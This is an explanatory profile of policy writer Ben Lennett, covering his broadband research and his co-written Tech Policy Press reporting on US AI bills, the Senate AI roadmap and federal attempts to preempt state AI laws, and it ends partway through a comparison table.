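# Ben Lennett's coverage of U.S. federal AI legislation at Tech Policy Press

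## Who is Ben Lennett, and what has he said in his own name?

Ben Lennett is a technology policy writer and researcher who was managing editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, from March 2023 to June 2026. In that job he co-wrote a monthly roundup of US technology policy that covered the AI bills before Congress, the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws, and the AI policies of Presidents Biden and Trump. The articles are a useful record of events as they unfolded, but they are harder to use as a guide to Lennett's own views because nearly all of them are co-written reporting. His solo opinion writing is a smaller body of work, mostly about broadband and online platforms.

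Justin Hendrix, the publication's chief executive and editor, and Bryan Jones, who now chairs its board, founded Tech Policy Press and supplied most of its initial funding. Tech Policy Press lists 2025 grants from the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network and the nonprofit Reset.tech, and a donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. It wants to advance a "pro-democracy movement" in technology policy, so it does not claim to be neutral about goals, but it does claim full editorial independence from its donors. It also says that opinions in its articles are those of their authors and not necessarily those of the publication, its board or its editors. An opinion piece published while Lennett was managing editor is therefore not evidence of his own view.

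Lennett came to the job from policy work. He studied political science at the University of Florida and earned a master's degree in public policy at American University. According to New America's *Benjamin Lennett*, he was policy director of the Open Technology Institute, the internet-policy arm of the Washington think tank New America, and later a senior research fellow there. As policy director he worked as an advocate, leading the institute's work on proposals for universal and affordable internet access. He also wrote for Slate, The Hill and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), which lists Tom Glaisyer, a New America colleague, as his co-author. His later biography, Tech Policy Press' *Ben Lennett*, adds policy analysis for foundations and governments, and says his main interest is the effect of social media and digital platforms on democracy.

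He joined Tech Policy Press in the year it hired its first staff. In *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023*, Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues (2023) counted more than 500 contributors to date. None of the 25 articles carries Lennett's byline, as one might expect of a managing editor. By January 2025, the outlet had received close to 700 applications for nine reporting fellowships (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*).

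Lennett was managing editor "through June 2026", according to an author's note in Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Two of the outlet's other editors signed the next roundup in his place, in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On August 26, Hendrix (2026), in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press*, introduced Lennett's successor, who had edited Mozilla's Internet Health Report. Hendrix did not discuss why Lennett had left, and the reason is not on record.

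### The broadband research

Lennett's fullest policy arguments date from 2012, and even these have co-authors. At the time, the United States was slipping in international rankings of broadband speed and price. Defenders of the American market argued that a large, thinly populated country costs more to wire than South Korea or the Netherlands. Lennett and four co-authors tried to avoid this objection in *The Cost of Connectivity* (Hussain, Kehl et al., 2012) by comparing cities rather than countries.

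In May and June 2012 the team visited the websites of internet providers in 22 cities, seven of them American, as a customer would. They recorded advertised speeds, monthly prices, fees, data limits and contract lengths for plans of at least 4 megabits per second (Mbps), then converted foreign prices into dollars at purchasing power parity, a rate that adjusts for differences in the cost of living. A selection of their results:

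| City | Best plan at about $35 a month | Fastest home plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 500 Mbps, $37.34 | 1,000 Mbps, $48.59 |
| San Francisco | 200 Mbps, $37.50 | 200 Mbps, $37.50 |
| Paris | 100 Mbps, $34.47 | 100 Mbps, $34.47 |
| New York | 25 Mbps, $34.99 | 150 Mbps, $159.98 |
| Los Angeles | 10 Mbps, $29.99 | 50 Mbps, $99.99 |
| Chattanooga | 6 Mbps, $24.95 | 1,000 Mbps, $317.03 |
| Mexico City | 4 Mbps, $37.75 | 40 Mbps, $211.99 |

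New York and Los Angeles fit the pattern of high prices and slow service, but San Francisco did not. Chattanooga matched Hong Kong for speed, but at more than six times the price. Hussain and colleagues attributed the differences to competition and cited both exceptions as support. San Francisco had several small local providers, and Chattanooga's city-owned network sold the gigabit plan. Elsewhere in the country, most people chose between one telephone company and one cable company. Two providers were available to 78 percent of households, and another 13 percent had only one.

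Their main remedy was "open access", a rule that makes an established provider lease capacity on its lines to rivals. France adopted such a rule in 2000, and the newcomer Free grew under it, first on leased lines and then on its own fiber. The United States had a similar rule for telephone lines after 1996 but gave it up; the number of American internet providers fell from over 9,000 in 2000 to just under 2,500 in 2005. The authors also wanted local governments to be free to build networks, which a number of states had made difficult by law. Lennett told the trade press that "policymakers must take action to create more competition" (Advanced Television, *US Internet slowest, most expensive*, 2012).

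*What is a Fair Price For Broadband?* (2013), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, when the institute updated the study, dismissed the cataloguing of advertised prices and speeds as an answer that was "clear, simple, and wrong". Advertised speeds are not delivered speeds, as Lennett and his co-authors had warned. The choice of cities is a bigger problem, because several were included for already ranking high for speed, so the results cannot represent whole countries. Danielle Kehl, a co-author, made a similar point after the White House cited the 2014 edition. In Broadband Breakfast's *The Cost of Connectivity*, she said the study compared Washington with Berlin, not the US with Germany.

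The price gap has held up fairly well. *The Cost of Connectivity 2020* covered 760 plans in 28 cities and again found that Americans paid more than people in Asia or Europe. The explanation for the gap is less certain. A table of prices can show that cities with more providers tend to have lower prices, but it can't rule out that other differences between the cities are the cause.

In December 2012 New America published a second paper, *Capping the Nation’s Broadband Future?*, on data caps, which are providers' monthly limits on how much a customer may download. Community Networks' *Bandwidth Caps are Unnecessary and Counterproductive* names Lennett as one of the paper's four authors. Providers defended caps as a way to control congestion. The paper argued that congestion happens at particular hours, while a monthly cap restrains people at every hour. Comcast, the largest cable company, had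 told the federal regulator that its cap "does not address the issue of network congestion".

The paper's other evidence was cost. The authors took figures from Comcast's reports to investors. Operating its internet service cost Comcast an average of $147 million a quarter in 2007, for just over 13 million customers, and $122 million in 2010, for 16.6 million. That works out at roughly $11 per customer per quarter, falling to about $7. The authors concluded that wireline caps existed to raise revenue and to protect cable television from online video. They cited a 2011 presentation in which Credit Suisse noted that billing by usage could make Netflix and Hulu less attractive. The presentation is evidence that providers had an incentive to use caps this way, but not that any one company acted on it. Operating costs exclude the expense of building a network, but the authors also found that several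 large providers were spending less on construction than before. They accepted that congestion was a more legitimate concern on mobile networks. They again recommended more competition, this time with rules on how the government auctions spectrum and with open reporting of data use.

### What he has written alone

Lennett's solo writing at Tech Policy Press includes two explainers from December 2024, neither of them about AI. No article on AI under his name alone is known.

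On December 6, Lennett (2024) published *TikTok Loses Appeal on Challenge to Law Requiring its Sale*, about a decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had given TikTok nine months to separate from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, or lose access to American app stores and web hosting. Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the parts of the law concerning TikTok "survive constitutional scrutiny", CBS News reported. When Lennett introduced the article to his followers, he described it as a discussion of the decision and what would come next, and did not say whether he agreed with the judges.

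Six days later, Lennett (2024) published *NTIA Seeks Approaches to Conduct Ethical Research of Online Services*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, was asking for comments on ethical guidelines for research with "pervasive data", its term for data about people collected through online services. The existing federal standard, the Common Rule, requires a review board to approve much federally supported research on human subjects. It applies to identifiable private information, so it may not cover a study of posts or browsing records without names attached. The new guidelines would be non-binding, according to NTIA's *Ethical Research with Online/Pervasive Data*.

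Most of the article describes the agency's questions and tells readers how to respond, but Lennett gives some judgments of his own under the heading "Why it matters". He called the initiative "an important contribution" to ethical standards, and he expected the incoming Trump administration to withdraw support from many kinds of research while other countries carried on. So he favoured public-interest research on platforms and was willing to say so briefly in a news article.

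Lennett is a little freer on his social media account, which carries the notice "Opinions are my own". On December 4, Lennett (2024) quoted another user's post on Bluesky, granted that it made valid observations, and added, "Silicon Valley though has always been anti-regulation and anti-government." He pointed to a 1996 text by John Perry Barlow, an early internet activist who had declared cyberspace independent of governments. This one-sentence historical correction fits with his earlier complaints about cable companies, but he made no proposal and did not mention AI. That month he also reposted other people's links to articles on generative AI, which is ordinary work for an editor promoting his publication and hardly shows that he agreed with the articles.

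Lennett's December 9 post on the Kids Online Safety Act was more typical. Two senators had released a new version of the bill, negotiated by the social media company X, and he simply linked to it and to the version the Senate had passed in July so that readers could compare them.

### Bills, executive orders and preemption

The children's safety bill is a fairly typical example of how federal legislation advances or stalls. A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber sends it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, then amends the bill and votes on whether to send it on at a session called a markup. The full chamber then votes on it "on the floor". The other chamber must pass the same text before the president can sign it into law. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. According to the list in Lau and colleagues,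 by June 2026 a Senate committee had approved the NO FAKES Act, on AI imitations of people's voices and likenesses, and the House had passed a bill on the use of AI at the Small Business Administration, but neither was law. Some sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Other bills are included in a larger package that Congress is keen to pass, as the TikTok law was with foreign aid in April 2024.

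An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, skips all of this. It can direct how agencies use powers and money they already have. According to Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy*, President Biden's October 2023 order told a federal standards agency to set rules for testing AI systems and required some developers to share safety test results with the government. Biden also wanted a new data privacy statute, but the order could only call on Congress to pass one. Orders are also weaker than statutes because a later president can revoke them with a signature. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, which argues for legislation, describes them as "easily rescindable at any time".

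Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, whether or not it replaces their rules with federal ones. A president can order this only with authority from the Constitution or a statute. How much state law a preemption clause overrides depends on its wording and how long it lasts. The House budget bill described in *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. A June 2026 discussion draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years and left states free to regulate how people use the models.

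States can override towns in much the same way, as they did with laws that kept local governments from building broadband networks. Lennett and his co-authors criticised those laws in 2012. They objected to the loss of a competitor and offered no general view about which level of government should decide.

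## Which Tech Policy Press coverage of AI laws did he write, and how was it made?

The monthly roundup began before Lennett worked on it. Carey and Hart (2022) wrote *March 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* a year before he joined Tech Policy Press. Both were at Freedman Consulting, a firm that works with foundations and nonprofits on technology policy. Their colleagues continued the series without him on the byline for another two years, and *February 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* still lists only Lau and Tolentino (2024), both of Freedman.

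On June 1, Lau and Tolentino (2024) announced in *May 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* a "closer collaboration" with Tech Policy Press that would include tracking bills and lawsuits. Lennett joined them on the next issue, *June 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2024), dated June 28, so he did not write the roundups on the Senate's AI meetings of autumn 2023. His earliest known article on AI legislation came out on May 15, 2024, and covered the plan that resulted from those meetings.

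### How a roundup is made

The long items in a 2024 roundup follow a fixed order. For example, in *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2024) began their item on SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable AI models, with a summary. The bill would make developers test such models for safety before releasing them and build in a way to turn them off. Under pressure from companies including Anthropic, Amazon and Alphabet, its sponsor had dropped a provision that would have let the state's attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill by the end of August.

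The next section, "Stakeholder Response", starts with the opponents here. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt universities and "little tech". Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill after its sponsor amended it. A reading list follows, with two Tech Policy Press opinion articles on California's proposals. One is about whether SB 1047 was a watchdog or a lapdog, and the other argues that the state's plans scared small developers as well as large ones.

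The authors did not say who was right. They also left out the bill's main threshold, a training cost above $100 million, which readers needed to know to judge Li's warning about small companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Short updates follow the long items, grouped by branch of government and then by civil society, industry and the courts. The issue ends with a list of bills, giving each one's number, sponsors and purpose. To describe a bill's purpose, the authors often quoted its official title or used language its sponsors would be happy with. In June, for instance, they wrote that the PREPARED for AI Act, on federal purchases of AI, would ensure "the federal government reaps the benefits of this technology". The lists are therefore more useful for finding bills and their sponsors than for judging whether the bills would work.

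Freedman's staff had settled on most of this format before Lennett arrived. *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023) already used the sequence of summary, response and reading list, and ended with a long digest of opinion polls. The roundups had dropped the polls by May 2024 and added updates on the courts and on international governance in June.

The format changed more between 2024 and 2026. By *April 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the series was labeled "Analysis". Lau and colleagues opened Lennett's last issue, for June 2026, with several paragraphs of prose instead of bullet points. They also included reactions in the summary, so a company's objection appears at the point in the story when the company made it. Many of the short updates had grown from a sentence or two into full paragraphs. The newer format is easier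 to follow as a story, but the older one made it easier to see who supported or opposed a bill.

### The nine closed Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said traditional committee hearings were not enough to deal with AI and promised a series of "AI Insight Forums". He hosted nine of them between September 13 and December 6 with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Across the forums, the senators moderated debates among more than 150 invited experts. After an opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as health and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security.

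The public could not attend. Patlan and colleagues reported that more than 65 senators came to the first session, along with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that tech giants could talk to senators in private and "answer no tough questions".

Gabby Miller, a staff writer at Tech Policy Press, used attendance lists, written statements and interviews with people who were in the room to piece together what happened inside the Senate's AI Insight Forums (*US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller, 2023). She updated the page from September 21 to December 8 and is its only listed author. Patlan and Lau (2023), in *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Fortune (2023) both referred readers to it for details.

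At the eighth Forum, Schumer gave 17 participants thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. This is Russell's recollection of a closed meeting, and he had signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful systems. The ninth Forum, on national security, had 21 participants, two of them from civil society groups and one from a labor union. Miller judged it "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine.

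### The article on the Senate AI roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a 31-page report known as the Senate AI roadmap. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024) covered it the same day in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. The senators had arranged their recommendations by the subjects of the Forums, and the three journalists rearranged them by whether Congress would have to spend money, write new laws, or study the question further.

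For funding, they listed a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, and better equipment for the agency that enforces export controls. The new laws they listed included a comprehensive privacy statute, rules on AI-generated child abuse material and a possible ban on "social scoring", the rating of citizens by their behavior. The subjects for study included worker displacement and whether the government should treat some AI systems as classified.

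The senators noted that it is difficult to assign blame when AI products act with varying degrees of autonomy. They asked committees to consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards for holding developers, deployers and users liable for harm. They wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply to high-risk uses of AI. Committees were to look for gaps, make sure that regulators could get the information they needed and, "if necessary", add requirements case by case, such as testing or an explanation of how a system works. The senators also noted that experts do not agree on a definition of AGI. They asked committees to find a better one, estimate how likely and how dangerous AGI would be, and then design a policy.

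Miller and colleagues quoted all three passages nearly in full. But they put the liability passage under new legislation, which makes it look more definite than it is, because the senators had only asked whether new legislation was needed.

They presented their list as a selection of key priorities, but it has two large omissions. The first is the roadmap's best-known number, a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. The second is the senators' approach to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Experts at the Forums had suggested regulating AI systems by the computing power used to train them, by their size or by their use. The senators preferred rules based on what a system can do, and they asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release. For a reader interested in AI safety,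 this is arguably the most important part of the roadmap.

The authors added almost no opinion. They gave some background on the Forums, reported Schumer's remark that innovation was his "North Star", and then presented the quotations. Their one pointed observation was that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of only two people invited to more than one Forum. Miller had made the same count in her tracker, but it is too low. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association both appear on the senators' list for the first Forum and in the tracker for the ninth.

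### Reactions to the roadmap

The follow-up, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, is credited to Miller and Hendrix (2024), not Lennett. It collected twenty statements, only two of them plainly favorable. Several critics had taken part in the Forums, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He said the senators had paid "superficial lip service" to civil rights and accountability. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the whole process a "stalling tactic".

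Much of the criticism concerned matters that Miller, Lennett and Hendrix had not covered the day before. AI Now and others feared that the $32 billion would go to the companies that already dominated AI. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to a sentence in which the senators merely acknowledged "that some have concerns" about AI systems treating groups of people unequally. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the report, two of them in the appendix.

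The praise came mostly from industry. IBM's chief executive commended the report, and the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, liked the absence of "AI scaremongering". In the May roundup, Lau and Tolentino also cited praise from TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, and from the Consumer Technology Association. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, welcomed much of the plan but thought the senators took "apocalyptic risks" too seriously.

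Supporters and critics mostly agreed that the roadmap was specific about spending and tentative about rules, but they disagreed about whether that was good. Its requests for money do name agencies and programs, while many of its passages on regulation are requests for committees to "consider" or "explore". The headline's "mostly" is a less reliable measure of opinion, because Miller and Hendrix printed what experts had sent them or posted publicly, and most of those experts worked for advocacy groups or universities.

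### The AI bills of 2024

Schumer had said that committees would turn the roadmap into separate bills and that Senator Amy Klobuchar's elections bill was almost ready. The Senate Rules Committee approved three of her election bills in May. In July, two of them failed on the floor when their supporters asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2024) gave the failed requests one line near the end of *July 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* and did not say who had objected or why.

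The same issue recorded more progress elsewhere. On July 31 the Senate Commerce Committee approved nine bills on AI and technical standards, and earlier that month the full Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. In September the House Science Committee approved eleven more AI bills, all by voice vote, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2024), in *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The main ones fared as follows:

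| Bill | What it would do | Progress in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Make it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and make platforms remove them | Passed the Senate | Lapsed; a new version passed Congress in April 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate | Lapsed |
| CREATE AI Act | Set up the shared research resource | Committees in both chambers | Lapsed; a House committee approved a new version in June 2026 |
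| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law | Senate committee | Lapsed |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Require risk assessments from companies using "critical-impact" AI | Senate committee | Lapsed |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates | Senate committee; failed on the floor | Lapsed |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require a notice on political ads made largely with AI | Senate committee; failed on the floor | Lapsed |

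All seven bills lapsed in January 2025 because the Congress ended before passing them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's sponsors had to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

Most of the bills that cleared a committee would have placed few duties on private companies. They directed agencies to do research, publish voluntary guidelines or teach people about AI. The Future of AI Innovation Act is typical. It would have directed the AI Safety Institute to develop voluntary benchmarks, as Lau and Tolentino (2024) explained in *April 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Accountability Act was an exception because it would have made risk assessments mandatory.

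Some of the bills came directly from the roadmap. The senators had suggested a campaign to educate the public about AI, and a month later Young introduced a bill to create one. In August, Rounds announced five AI bills, including one that would let financial firms experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions".

The roadmap had also called for a strong federal privacy law. The leading candidate, the American Privacy Rights Act, at first included safeguards against discrimination by algorithms. In the June roundup, Lau and colleagues reported that the drafters had removed them, more than 50 civil society groups had protested, and a House committee had then canceled its vote amid opposition from Republican leaders. They also reported the industry's complaint that the bill overrode too little state law.

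The shared research resource survived without a statute. Lau and Tolentino (2024), in *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported the launch of a pilot version under President Biden's executive order. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* listed $30 million for the pilot in a pending spending package. Another small item from the roadmap was a proposal to let small businesses spend federally backed loans on software. A bill of the same name passed the House 414 to 4 in June 2026.

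### His influence as editor

Lennett was managing editor when Miller was compiling her tracker and when she and Hendrix were collecting reactions to the roadmap. A managing editor can usually commission, reject, cut and rewrite articles, so he may well have contributed to both. However, neither page has an editing credit, and Hendrix, as chief executive and editor, ranked above him. The absence of Lennett's name from the reactions article doesn't suggest that he disagreed with it, since he may have been busy with something else.

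The joint bylines are not much more informative. Four people signed the July 2024 roundup and five signed the August one, with no indication of who wrote the items on AI. Tech Policy Press clearly became more involved that summer. The closing note listed Hart at Freedman as the contact for comments in May, both Hart and the publication in June, and only the publication in July. This doesn't show whether Lennett, Miller or Hendrix did the extra work.

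## How did his coverage report the attempts to override state AI laws?

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate removed it in July. Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, and Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat jointly proposed a narrower preemption of state AI laws. Lennett co-wrote roundups on every stage of this dispute and was the sole author of one article about it. He did not co-write *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* or *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, both by Lau and Frame (2026).

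### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the bill in May by 215 votes to 214. Its moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a simplified output to influence or replace a human decision. The moratorium would probably have blocked a state rule on software that scores job applicants. In the May 2025 roundup, Lau and colleagues reported experts' concern that the definition could cover "any meaningful use of a computer".

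The two main exemptions let states go on enforcing laws with criminal penalties and, in principle, laws that apply generally and not only to AI. Lau and colleagues thought the wording of the second exemption would make it hard for most civil laws to qualify, and they expected years of litigation. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

The authors gave each side a sentence. House Republicans, tech industry groups and think tanks such as the free-market R Street Institute argued that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would hold back innovation, and they compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. Democrats, state lawmakers, attorneys general and seven named advocacy groups called the moratorium overbroad and anti-democratic. The authors' wording leaned toward the opponents. They described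 the provision as "buried deep" in the bill, and none of the eight articles on their reading list has a title that favors it.

### How the Senate changed it and then removed it

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills, so in early June the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. A state that took funds from Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.5 billion program to build internet networks, would have to stop regulating AI for ten years.

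*June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covers the next three weeks. Cruz rewrote the condition so that it seemed to apply only to states that took a share of a new $500 million. Democrats objected that the Commerce Department could still apply it to the full $42.5 billion, most of which the department had promised to states but not finally approved. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel at the agency that runs the program, made the same argument in Tech Policy Press. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, twice let the provision go forward. The account is unusually detailed about broadband funding, Lennett's old field, though he may not have written it.

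In the last days of June, Cruz agreed to cut the term to five years and exempt certain kinds of law. Lau and colleagues reported this in half a sentence and left out the most important part, a condition on the exemption. According to a statement at the time by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, Cruz had made the deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect laws on child sexual abuse material and her state's ELVIS Act, which covers the imitation of artists' voices. The deal exempted such laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC argued that many laws protecting people from AI must burden it to work, so the exemption might have saved very little.

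Blackburn dropped the deal within a day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

The lopsided vote doesn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. The letters that Lau and colleagues cited are better evidence of opposition in the states, because 260 state legislators signed one and seventeen Republican governors signed another. Lau and colleagues quoted Weiner and Cantwell against the measure and Cruz's office in its defense. The quotation from Cruz's office is about which states would have to comply, so the June issue contains no argument for why one national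 rule would be better.

A month later, in *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) briefly recounted the vote and wrote that it "reinforced criticism" of the moratorium's substance. They also reported that Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee behind the moratorium, was considering a two-year version, and that Cruz planned a separate AI bill.

### The defense bill and the executive order

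In November 2025, Trump asked Congress to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defense authorization bill. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Two aides told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that House Republican leaders were pressing ahead with a proposal. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the effort was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

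Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, gave this attempt one paragraph among the short updates. They contrasted Cruz, who wanted a single standard to compete with China, with two other Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley, who saw it as a favor to Big Tech. The lead item covered Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The fund had raised over $100 million and was spending some of it to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Here Lau, Tolentino and Lennett did quote the industry's case, including Leading the Future's claim that the bill was an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. They also printed Bores's reply and criticism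 from legislators in Vermont and Utah.

Trump signed his executive order on December 11. It gave several agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and write a policy denying some BEAD money to states that had them.
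- Other agencies were to review their grants and consider withholding them from states whose laws conflicted with the administration's aims.

The order could not cancel state laws, so states could keep enforcing them until a court or Congress stopped them. The task force could argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with a federal statute, but the second argument is weak where Congress has passed no statute on the subject. Agencies need authority from Congress to attach new conditions to grants.

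*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), which Lennett co-wrote, quoted eight critics of the order, including DeSantis, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and four advocacy groups. One critic, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the central legal point that "only Congress can preempt state laws". For the other side, the article paraphrased Trump and his adviser David Sacks, who said the administration would leave child safety laws alone. It quoted no supporter outside the government.

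The December issue has two other weaknesses. It never directly reported that preemption had failed in the defense bill, although it gave the bill its own item. Readers must infer this from critics who said Congress had now rejected the idea twice. Elsewhere, the issue called the order "the Trump Administration's AI moratorium", which suggests that the order suspended state laws.

The order's effects were slower and more indirect. The Justice Department announced its task force in January, according to Tech Policy Press's roundup for that month. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list. Even so, the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's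 AI law. It had never before joined a case against a state AI law, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A judge then paused enforcement without deciding whether the law was valid. Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for the pause because legislators might amend the law.

### Lennett's article of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation. Lennett (2026) covered it the same day in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, his only known solo article on AI legislation. The White House wanted Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on consumers and children, their control over where companies build data centers, and their rules for their own use of AI. Lennett also described a draft bill from Blackburn that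 combined preemption with federal protections for children and artists.

His explanation of the politics is the most useful part. Blackburn had argued in 2025 that Congress should not block the states until it had passed a child safety law of its own. Lennett wrote that Republicans hoped combining the two subjects would win over lawmakers who had resisted the moratorium. He thought the bill's prospects might depend as much on Republicans in the states as on agreement in Congress, citing a letter of protest to Trump from more than 50 Republican state lawmakers. He made one mistake, dating the House vote on the moratorium to July 2025 instead of May.

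Lennett took his quotations mostly from official documents and the lawmakers' letter, and he quoted no company or advocacy group. *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) covered the same events twelve days later and added three critics but no outside supporter. One of the critics, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, predicted that the framework would be "dead on arrival in Congress". The quotations may differ only because one piece is a same-day news story and the other is a monthly digest of reactions. The roundup also explains Blackburn's role in nearly the same words as Lennett's article, a rare clue that he supplied that passage.

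### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covers jobs, education and research, but the dispute over state laws concerns its rules for frontier models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

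Those companies would have a year to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor within that year and every six months afterward. The auditor would check whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its safety measures were adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

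Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or a loss of control over the model. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count as a new one.

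In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The bill is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium:

| | House moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
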